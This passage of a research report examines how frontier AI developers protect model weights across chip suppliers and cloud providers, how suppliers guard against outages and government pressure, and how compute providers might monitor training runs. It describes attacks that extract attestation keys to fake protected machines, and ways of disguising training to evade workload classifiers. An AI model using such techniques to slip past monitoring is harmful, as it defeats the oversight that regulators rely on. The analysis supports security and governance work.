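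For Trainium, Amazon instead relies on its Nitro system, which came up in the dispute over insiders. According to AWSInsider (2024), Amazon says that Nitro also prevents its staff from accessing data that customers send to Trainium chips. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also offers attestation of the server's software. But Jang found no public evidence that Trainium encrypts its memory, so customers still have to trust Amazon.

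| System | Memory | Links | Attestation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | CPU and GPU inside one TEE | Encrypted throughout the rack | CPUs, GPUs and switches | 72 GPUs |
| AMD MI350 and MI400 | CPU memory encrypted; GPU relies on the CPU's TEE | Encrypted between GPUs in MI400 | GPU identity and CPU | Up to 72 linked GPUs in MI400 |
| Google TPU 8tx | AMD host CPUs with a TEE; no on-chip encryption in earlier TPUs | Encrypted between servers in Google's own service | Google's security chip, in its own service | Inference and small training jobs |
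| Amazon Trainium | Server memory encrypted; no public evidence for the accelerator | Encrypted between servers | Server software | Network built for large training jobs |

Several of Anthropic's suppliers could offer Nvidia's version. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft, SpaceX's AI business, Lambda and Nscale among the clouds adopting it, but doesn't show that they use it for Claude. Google and Amazon together account for about 84 percent of Anthropic's minimum payments to the three hyperscalers, and those contracts are mostly for TPUs and Trainium. Much of Anthropic's capacity is therefore on chips whose makers had documented less protection for weights in use.

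### How much it slows a model down

The best-known measurements, reported in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), cover the easiest case, in which openly available language models run on single GPUs. Turning the protection on slowed most typical requests by less than 7 percent, and the slowdown was close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Nearly all of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU.

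On Hopper, the CPU can't pass data directly to the GPU, so it encrypts the data and leaves it in unprotected memory for the GPU to collect and decrypt. An inference server moves little data this way once a model is loaded, but a training cluster constantly moves large amounts of data between chips, so the 7 percent figure is weak evidence about training. Nertney and Mandakolathur expect newer hardware to be faster because it can skip the extra copying, but they give no measurements. Google says only that the performance impact on its confidential Nvidia machines is "minimal." AWS says that encrypting the network between its servers does not reduce performance.

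Even a small slowdown matters when chips are scarce. A developer that lost 7 percent of its output would need about 7.5 percent more chips to serve the same customers.

### What variety costs and what it buys

A developer that uses several makes of chip must do most of the security work separately for each. Its key service must verify attestations from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and from Intel where Intel CPUs run the servers. Each company uses its own root keys and attestation format. For each platform, the developer must decide which combinations of hardware, firmware and software may receive the weights. It must also review each platform's new firmware, install patches and withdraw approval from old versions.

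It is easy to forget to take retired versions of the TEE program off the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw and use it to request the key. The service would release the key if that version were still on the list.

Suppose each platform has two serious flaws a year and the developer takes ten days to deal with each. With one platform, the developer's weights are exposed for 20 days a year. With four platforms, they could be exposed for up to 80 days, because a thief needs only one vulnerable fleet. Keeping the most sensitive weights on protected hardware would help, but Jang expects this to get harder as fleets become more mixed.

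Using several makes of chip also has an advantage, because a flaw in one maker's chips may not affect the others. If a researcher reported a serious flaw in Nvidia's protection, a developer that used only Nvidia GPUs would have to keep serving from vulnerable machines or shut down. A developer with four platforms could cut off its Nvidia fleet's access to the keys and keep serving from the other three. This helps most when the developer learns of the flaw before a thief uses it. It also helps when different fleets hold different models, because a theft from one fleet then exposes only some of them.

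Platforms from different makers are less independent than they appear. AMD's CPU protection, SEV-SNP, secures AMD's own systems and many of the servers that hold Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the TPU 8tx also uses AMD CPUs. A serious flaw in AMD's CPUs could therefore weaken three of the four makers' systems at once. Trainium and Vera Rubin, which has Nvidia's own CPUs, might not be affected.

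### Physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the newest protections from Intel and AMD. They extracted secret keys from servers of both makes (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025, *TEE.fail*). Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines in good standing, and the equipment cost under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). With those keys, the researchers could also pass Nvidia's attestation while running GPU jobs with no protection. Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had already worked on servers with an older type of memory.

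According to Schneier (2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), the attacker needs both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An outside hacker would rarely have both, and most technicians wouldn't either. But a host whose executives wanted the weights, as in Habryka's scenario, would have both from the start.

AMD and Intel don't promise to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the result and says AMD plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is designed to resist. Intel (2025) likewise said the research did not change its position that these attacks are out of scope.

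Nvidia's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but say Nvidia aims to protect against devices that listen in on memory connections. On Hopper and Blackwell systems, however, Nvidia leaves AMD and Intel to protect the server's main memory, and both exclude such attacks. A developer that read only Nvidia's document could expect more protection than the whole server provides.

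A single stolen attestation key might do damage well beyond the machine it came from. If a key service accepts any genuine chip, a thief could use the stolen key to make an unprotected computer look like a protected one and request the weights. A stricter service would release the weights only to listed machines at known sites. This would stop many outsiders but might not stop the host that runs those machines.

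RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) calls for trusted execution environments (TEEs) that include protection against physical attacks, which AMD and Intel say their CPU protections don't provide. Confidential computing still helps protect weights from a host's administrators, most of whom work remotely, but it doesn't replace guards, cameras and escorts.

### Confidentiality and oversight

Confidential computing makes it harder for a host to steal a model, but also harder for the host to tell a government what its customers are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that even so, compute providers could probably tell large training runs from inference, and estimate how much compute a customer has used, from information they mostly have already. A host that can't read a customer's code or data still knows how many chips the customer rents, what it pays, how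 much power the machines draw and how much traffic passes between them.

Nvidia's full confidential mode removes some useful signals. The GPU turns off its performance counters, which record how hard different parts of the chip are working, and limits the management channel to basic information about the card's health. Nvidia turns the counters off because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A host trying to classify a workload for a regulator would want to infer the same thing, and would have to do so from rougher evidence.

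Attestation could replace some of what is lost and reveal things that hosts can't verify today. A regulator and a developer could agree on a small program that counts the arithmetic in a training run and reports only the total. The chip would attest that it ran the agreed program, so the regulator could check the total without seeing the code, the data or the weights. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers might one day prove more detailed facts this way, such as what type of data they trained on or whether they ran a particular safety test, but note that this needs more research.

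Signed reports might also help with jobs that move between providers, because they could include fingerprints of the weights at the start and end of each job. If a job at one provider began with the weights that a job at another had produced, the fingerprints would match, and the regulator would know to add the two totals. But changing a single number in the weights would change the fingerprint, so the developer would also have to account for any changes it made to the weights between jobs.

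Such reports would cover only the chips that produce them. A developer could report accurately on its Nvidia clusters while training another model on hardware with no suitable attestation, so a regulator would still need hosts to say how many chips each customer has. The regulator would also have to decide whose checks to accept. In Google's 2025 system, for example, Google's servers compared attestations with the company's internal reference values, although it planned to let outside experts inspect the process.

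Physical attacks are a more serious problem for oversight than for protecting weights. A thief has to get into someone else's data center, but a developer that wanted to understate its training might own the machines or have a cooperative host. The developer could take as long as it needed to extract an attestation key and then sign false reports. A regulator could make this riskier by inspecting a random sample of servers for tampering and comparing the totals in the signed reports with the number of chips and the power they used.

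## How several suppliers protect a developer against outages, attack and withdrawal

To be secure, a frontier developer needs continuity and independence as well as secrecy for its weights. Continuity means that its models keep running when a machine, a building or a whole company fails. Independence means that no supplier can control it by threatening to cut it off. Adding hosts usually hurts secrecy, because a thief needs only one weak host. But it helps continuity, because the developer can keep serving customers as long as enough of its hosts still work, and it helps independence, because losing one of ten suppliers does far less damage than losing the only one.

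Protecting checkpoints from loss can conflict with protecting them from theft. If a developer keeps every checkpoint of a training run in one well-guarded building, they are hard to steal, but a fire could destroy months of work. Storing a second copy elsewhere solves that problem but gives thieves another target.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems caused most of the big cloud outages of 2026, and cyberattacks caused few, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Outages in 2025 had similar causes. In June, Google sent a faulty policy update to its cloud regions worldwide within seconds, which crashed a program that checks incoming requests. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, stored some data at Google, so some of its services failed too. In October, a bug in Amazon's system for looking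 up internal addresses disrupted its Northern Virginia region for about 15 hours. In November, Cloudflare broke its own network with an oversized configuration file. Many users couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude because OpenAI and Anthropic, which rented from mostly different clouds, both relied on Cloudflare to carry their web traffic.

| Outage | Length | Cause | Effect on AI services | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
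| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Over 7 hours | Faulty policy update | Login problems at OpenAI | Company statements |
| Amazon, Northern Virginia, October 2025 | About 15 hours | Bug in internal address system | AI search company Perplexity offline | Company statements |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 6 hours | Oversized configuration file | ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach | Company statements |
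| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, from March 2026 | Over 6 months in places | Drone strikes | Cloud customers had to move their work | Haranas |
| SpaceX, Memphis, September 2026 | About 3.5 hours for some Grok services | Not published | Grok disrupted, and possibly Claude | Xinhua |
| Google Cloud, London, October 2026 | About 6 hours | Power cable fault; backup power didn't start promptly | Banks and hospitals lost cloud services | Haranas |
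| Microsoft, November 2026 | Over 24 hours | Network upgrade and a hidden bug | Copilot down; OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers affected | Haranas |
| Claude, November 23, 2026 | 1 hour 18 minutes | Not published | Errors in multiple Claude models | IsAIDownNow |

Renting from several providers did not keep Claude fully available on the morning of September 3, 2026, when ChatGPT and Grok also had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but rarely hit all three at once. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), SpaceX confirmed a failure at its Memphis site and apologized to its "impacted compute partners." Anthropic, which rents capacity there, blamed an unspecified infrastructure issue. OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok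 Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies identified no common cause.

ChatGPT's fault looks like a coincidence, but the Memphis failure could well explain Claude's errors. If it does, Anthropic's other suppliers did not take on enough of the work to prevent a disruption. A business that kept Grok as its backup for Claude could also have lost both at once, because Anthropic was using machines belonging to Grok's developer.

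The outage of November 23 probably started inside Anthropic. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) quotes the company's status updates, which show that it identified the cause within eight minutes and deployed a fix ten minutes later. When a fault affects multiple models at once and the developer can fix it so quickly, it is more likely to be in the developer's own software than in a supplier's data center. The errors affected Anthropic's website, its coding tools and its direct service for programmers. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have had no trouble, since each of those companies runs its own entry point to Claude.

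Having several suppliers may still help despite this evidence. When one supplier breaks down and the developer shifts the traffic in time, customers notice nothing and the press has nothing to report. Haranas's list of the year's ten biggest outages includes a series of Claude outages in August, but also an outage of Gemini, which Google runs mostly on its own hardware. A fair test would need the failure rates of each supplier and of each developer's service, and nobody has published both.

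### How much a second supplier helps

Suppose a supplier is available 99.9 percent of the time, and so is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If a developer has two such suppliers and their failures are independent, both are down at once for one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year.

Shared causes change this result dramatically. Let u be the share of time each supplier is down, here 0.001, and let β be the fraction of that downtime that comes from something both suppliers share. The chance that both are down at a given moment is then

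P(both down) = βu + ((1 − β)u)²

The first term is the shared failures, and the second is the coincidences.

| Downtime from shared causes (β) | Both down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4.4 hours |

If only a tenth of the two suppliers' downtime has a shared cause, they fail together about a hundred times as often as independent suppliers would. Adding a third supplier with the same shared causes would cut the 53 minutes of joint downtime by less than a minute, so the developer would gain much more by removing a shared cause.

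The developer's own software is one of those shared causes, because every request passes through its login and routing systems before reaching any supplier. If those systems are available 99.9 percent of the time, customers will lose about 8.8 hours of service a year even if the suppliers never fail.

A backup also needs enough spare capacity to take on the extra work. If n suppliers share the load equally, losing one increases the load on each of the others by a fraction 1/(n − 1).

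| Equal suppliers | Extra load on each of the rest | Highest everyday use that leaves enough room |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 25% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 90% |

Having more suppliers makes a backup cheaper. To cover the loss of any one supplier, a developer with two equal suppliers has to buy twice the capacity it needs, while a developer with five has to buy a quarter more. But if all five run at 95 percent of capacity, losing one leaves enough for only 84 percent of the work, and the developer has to slow some customers down or turn them away. If the suppliers are unequal, losing the largest is harder to absorb. Losing one that does 40 percent of the work puts 67 percent more load on the rest.

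Anthropic told investors that demand exceeded its compute, so it probably had little spare capacity in 2026. If it lost a supplier, it could still protect its customers by pausing research, which uses most of its machines. Suppose a developer has five equal suppliers, all fully busy, and uses a third of its capacity to serve customers and the rest for research. After losing one supplier, it could keep serving everyone if it cut research by 30 percent. But the remaining chips would need to run the same models, and the weights would need to be at the remaining suppliers already or arrive quickly. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second.

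Keeping weights ready on research machines gives thieves more places to steal them from. A developer can reduce this risk by storing an encrypted copy at each backup site and releasing the key only in an emergency. This works only if the key service does not run at the supplier that has failed.

### Attacks on data centers

In March 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit several Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and some of the firefighting caused water damage. Drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks later.

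Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power failure should affect only one of them. When Iranian strikes hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, this separation worked better in the UAE. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, while damage to several zones effectively took the whole Bahrain region offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline in September. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that spreading data between zones gives limited protection when an attack destroys several facilities in one region.

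Distance protected customers here more than variety of suppliers did. A customer with a copy in another Amazon region could move there, but a customer with copies at two companies in Bahrain might have lost both to the same attack. A developer that wants protection against war has to consider where its sites are as well as who supplies them. Several of Anthropic's biggest contracts are for sites in the United States, which are much less exposed to drones but may share a power grid or be hit by the same storm.

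A training run is harder to protect than a finished model. A developer can serve a finished model from elsewhere within minutes if a copy and free chips are available. If it loses its main training cluster, it needs another of similar size, which it can rarely find at short notice. Recent checkpoints stored far away would at least let the developer resume the run later without starting over.

### Suppliers that want the chips themselves

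A supplier can also choose to stop delivering. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft need computing capacity for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs." Anthropic added that these companies may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements, which "could inform their competitive strategies." A host that knows how many chips a developer has ordered, and for when, can guess roughly when the developer's next large model is coming.

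Using several suppliers makes a developer less vulnerable to any one of them. If Google delays a delivery, Anthropic can rely more on Amazon, at least for models that run on both companies' chips. Each supplier also sees only its own part of the developer's plans. But the hyperscalers are most likely to want their chips back when compute is scarce everywhere, so several could reduce a developer's supply at the same time, leaving it with fewer alternatives when it needs them.

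SpaceX has the clearest right to withdraw. Willison and Bloomberg reported in May that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors worked out from Anthropic's amended filing that either side can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March. Anthropic could therefore lose SpaceX's capacity by the end of May 2027. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says Elon Musk has said that SpaceX may need to take the capacity back if compute gets extremely tight.

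Losing SpaceX as a supplier would hurt Anthropic, which would pay it about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments to all its other suppliers at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027, or $3.8 billion a month. SpaceX's share of the computing is probably smaller than its share of the bill, because Anthropic says that short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable long-term compute.

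SpaceX would also lose a great deal by withdrawing. Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This makes a sudden withdrawal less likely, unless SpaceX comes to value its own AI work more than the rent. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to leave SpaceX first, once cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

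Some of that capacity may arrive late or never. Of the $213.8 billion in commitments that are conditional or that a party can terminate, Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027. One of these, worth $34.9 billion, ends if the neocloud Lambda can't secure the lease for its building. Another requires Nscale only to make its best efforts to find financing. Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue, and predicted that many neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with them. But if lenders do pull back, they will probably pull back from many neoclouds at once, so ten contracts with such companies would offer much less protection than ten contracts with suppliers whose risks were unrelated.

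Anthropic Direct reduces the company's dependence on competitors but doesn't remove it, since the first large leases are for TPUs, which Google designs.

### A government's pressure on all suppliers at once

Using several suppliers can protect a developer against problems with any one of them, but it gives much less protection against a government that is an important customer of them all. Anthropic came close to having that weaker protection tested in February 2026.

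The US Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under terms that restricted lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In September 2025, according to Anthropic's court petition, the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two. On February 27, the department's deadline for Anthropic to accept its terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then wrote that nobody who does business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

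Taken literally, this would have barred almost all of Anthropic's suppliers from selling it computing capacity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the legal basis was unclear but the consequences could be disastrous, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also supply the military. Splitting its work among three hyperscalers would not have helped Anthropic, since all three would have had to choose between the company and the Pentagon.

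The formal notice of March 4 was much narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it applied only to the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. According to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*, Google and Amazon also kept offering Claude outside defense work. Anthropic signed its largest compute contracts after the designation, so the dispute did not cut off its supply of chips.

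The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 helps explain why. It lets an agency refuse to buy from a supplier and bar contractors from using that supplier in the agency's work. These powers don't obviously extend to a cloud company that rents servers to Anthropic for Anthropic's own business. Before using them, the agency must also determine that it has no less intrusive way to reduce the risk.

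In September, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted that Claude posed a supply chain risk because Anthropic builds restrictions into it. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing military operation overseas. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish the company for its political views.

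In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had ruled the other way in a case about a parallel designation, finding illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the court's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The ruling still stood on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

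CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for computer and communications companies, criticizes the ruling for widening the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaving contractors uncertain. A cloud company unsure of the limits may avoid a disputed customer even when the law permits the sale. The government also has plenty of informal influence over suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon signed AI contracts in May 2026 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX. All five supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity.

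The Pentagon also worried about depending on a supplier that could refuse its requests. Anthropic argued that it could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the model was running on classified systems. The department answered that Anthropic could still change each new version before delivering it. Some contractors had avoided this problem by using models from several AI developers. Lockheed Martin, for example, expected minimal effects from dropping Claude because it did not depend on any single vendor of language models.

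To protect itself from pressure by one government, a developer would need suppliers outside that government's reach. That would be difficult, since US companies design nearly all the chips that frontier developers use and US export rules can apply abroad. Foreign hosts would also expose the developer to pressure from other governments. Complete independence would have a drawback too, because a government's influence over suppliers could help it enforce reasonable safety rules.

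### Leaving a compromised supplier

If intruders break into one supplier, a developer with several can stop using that supplier without shutting down its own service. The developer would first send new requests to the other suppliers and cancel any passwords or keys that the compromised supplier holds for the developer's systems. The break-ins at Fireworks AI showed how much damage intruders can do with such credentials. The developer would then set its key service to stop releasing the key for the model weights to that supplier's machines, so that no new server there could load the model.

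Cancelling a key doesn't remove the weights from the memory of servers that are already running. The developer has to shut those servers down, so it must either control the machines itself or trust the supplier to comply. Cancelling the key also doesn't help if a thief has already copied both the key and the encrypted file. The developer can encrypt its other copies with a new key, but the stolen copy will keep working. Leaving quickly therefore limits what else a thief can take, including unfinished models, but doesn't undo an earlier theft.

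If a developer with only one supplier suspects a break-in there, it has to switch everything off to close that host, which is a much harder decision than closing one of several. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $184 million a day. A company of that size with a single host would be tempted to wait for stronger evidence. With five hosts and enough spare capacity, it could close one on suspicion and reopen it if the alarm proved false. Extra suppliers can therefore protect secrecy as well, but only after the developer has noticed that something is wrong.

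The ability to leave can also help a developer negotiate. It might ask for better logs, stricter vetting of staff or site inspections, and move its most valuable models if the supplier refuses. The threat is credible only if the developer has another supplier to move to and can stop paying the current one. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is its best in this respect, because Anthropic could leave SpaceX more easily than any other supplier, and SpaceX would lose over a third of its revenue. However, SpaceX could also withdraw more quickly than the others. The hyperscalers have much less to lose if Anthropic leaves, because it owes them minimum payments into the 2030s. No developer appears to have publicly described using this kind of bargaining power to get better security.

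### What suppliers still have in common

Different cloud providers often buy the same hardware. Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX all rent out Nvidia GPUs, so a faulty Nvidia driver could disrupt all of them. OpenAI is more exposed to this than Anthropic, which also runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Using different chips gives less protection further up the supply chain, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the leading chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. If TSMC's factories stopped, existing data centers would keep running, but a developer planning to triple its capacity in two years would have to change its plans.

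Shared login systems can cause more trouble than shared chips. On November 15, 2026, a network fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region also disrupted sign-ins to its identity service, according to outages.live's *AWS* (2026). If a developer's engineers used one such service to log in to every cloud, an outage could leave them unable to control machines that were still working at four suppliers. The developer needs a separate emergency login, which it must guard carefully because a thief could use it too.

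Software updates can also cause failures in many places at once. US officials ruled out cyberattacks as the cause of a series of outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other organizations. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed companies' efforts to patch flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models have found thousands of flaws in a few months, leaving administrators less time to test each fix. If all of a developer's hosts install the same bad patch on the same day, they may all fail. Updating five hosts one at a time, three days apart, would catch many bad patches early, but would leave the last host open to thieves for 12 extra days. A developer should probably install urgent security fixes faster and spread out the rest.

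Moving work between different chips takes preparation. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that network delays and mismatched chips made it hard for SpaceX to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. 凤凰网科技 adds that the other sites were more than 10 miles away and that Colossus 1 mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. In a shared training run, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. If one company can't easily join nearby sites that all use Nvidia chips, a developer can't expect to replace a lost Nvidia cluster with spare TPUs from several other suppliers.

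Inference is easier to move, but the extra complexity of using several kinds of hardware can cause faults. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of requests to one model. The other two involved TPUs. Anthropic said it runs Claude on several kinds of hardware and has to check that they all give answers of the same quality. A developer with one kind of chip would have fewer checks to do, but no other hardware to switch to.

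A developer may have to pay for capacity that it no longer uses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments remain. Suppose a developer pays five suppliers $1 billion a month each and leaves one for security reasons. If the contract still binds it and replacement capacity costs 30 percent more, its monthly bill rises from $5 billion to $6.3 billion. That gives it a strong reason to stay with a host that it no longer fully trusts. If demand falls, the same contracts will leave it with plenty of spare machines when it may struggle to pay for them.

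## What a compute provider can see and measure

Every company that rents hardware to a developer keeps records of what it supplied, including how many chips and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use these records, and the providers that hold them, to check whether developers follow AI rules. The providers would be regulatory intermediaries, meaning private companies that keep records, run checks or enforce rules on a government's behalf.

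### Four roles and their parallels in banking

To combat money laundering, banks already have to identify their customers, keep records of payments, question unusual ones and block some of them. Heim and colleagues propose four similar roles for compute providers.

| Role | What a compute provider would do | What a bank does | Adopted by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect weights, code and data from theft | Protects customers' money and data | General security rules only; NIST's AI guidance is voluntary |
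| Keeping records | Store data on who used how much compute | Keeps records of customers and payments | Proposed in the US in 2024 for foreign customers |
| Verifying | Check who customers are and whether their work matches what they declared | Checks identities and asks about unusual payments | Ownership checks, in effect, under a US export rule; no checks of workloads |
| Enforcing | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | Blocks payments and freezes accounts | For some foreign-owned customers, under the same export rule |

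Providers would keep most of these records private, sharing them only when the law required it or they suspected a violation. For example, a developer might tell its provider that it is training several small models, rather than one large model that it would have to report. The provider would compare this claim with how the developer used the chips and alert the regulator if the two didn't match.

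Governments have adopted only parts of this scheme. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A narrower US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license when a data center uses advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. To comply, a host has to find out who controls its customers and turn some of them away. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The rule therefore gives the government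 little information about what US developers are training. No government appears to require hosts to classify their customers' workloads or count the FLOP they use.

A compute provider has to infer what a customer did with the chips, whereas a bank knows exactly how much money moved. But providers have far fewer customers to watch, since only a few companies can afford a frontier training run.

### What hosts already record

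Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table lists the signals they identified, from least to most intrusive.

| Signal | Examples | Already collected? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing | Names, payment details, login locations | Yes | Often, with false details |
| Hardware configuration | Number and type of chips, their connections, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Almost impossible |
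| Power and network use | Electricity drawn, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Chip-level activity | How busy the processors and memory are | By some providers | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Hosts don't normally look |

The number of chips a customer uses and the hours it uses them are the hardest signals to fake, because the host knows which chips it has supplied. They also reveal few of the customer's secrets, so a more intrusive signal is not always more reliable. Identity checks matter most when a customer may be a front company, since hosts already know who developers such as Anthropic are.

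The rental arrangement also affects what a host can see. In a managed cloud service, the host can measure almost everything except code and data. In a bare-metal cluster, it would have to get chip-level readings from the developer's software, although it still controls the network. The operator of a leased site may see little more than power, cooling and the lines out of the building. Frontier developers often use bare-metal clusters and leased sites, so their hosts may have less information than the table suggests. Nvidia's confidential mode also removes some chip-level readings.

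### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring from outside signals whether a customer is training a model, running one or doing something else. The simplest method uses only the hardware configuration. A customer that rents tens of thousands of accelerators with very fast links between them is probably training a large model. Steady chip use and little internet traffic would strengthen that guess.

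Heim and colleagues suggest that a host could identify workloads more precisely by running samples on each type of cluster it offers and training a classifier to recognize their patterns. The host would also ask large customers to declare what they are doing, and investigate when the classifier's result contradicted the declaration or was inconclusive.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) labeled 3,430 jobs on a research cluster, all of them training runs, and set the task of identifying which of 26 types of neural network each job was training. One of the paper's baseline methods got 93 percent right from a minute of measurements, and later work on the same data reached 95 percent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this result as 95 percent accuracy in identifying AI training, but neither figure measures how well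 a host could tell training from inference, because the data included no inference jobs.

Heim and colleagues had other reasons not to apply the result to frontier clusters. Researchers had run most of the labeled jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software than real customers use, and on only a few hardware setups. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a host has 1,000 large jobs, and 10 are frontier training runs. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time for both groups would flag about 9 or 10 of the real runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be wrong.

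*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine standard GPU readings, such as power draw and memory use. The readings were taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training in new ways and improving the classifier in response. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught only 43 to 87 percent of training that used the hardest single-GPU disguises, which exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked.

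A host can trust these readings only if it controls the software that reports them, which it doesn't on a bare-metal cluster. A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test with a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. Their improved classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects when training updates the weights raised this to at least 98 percent.

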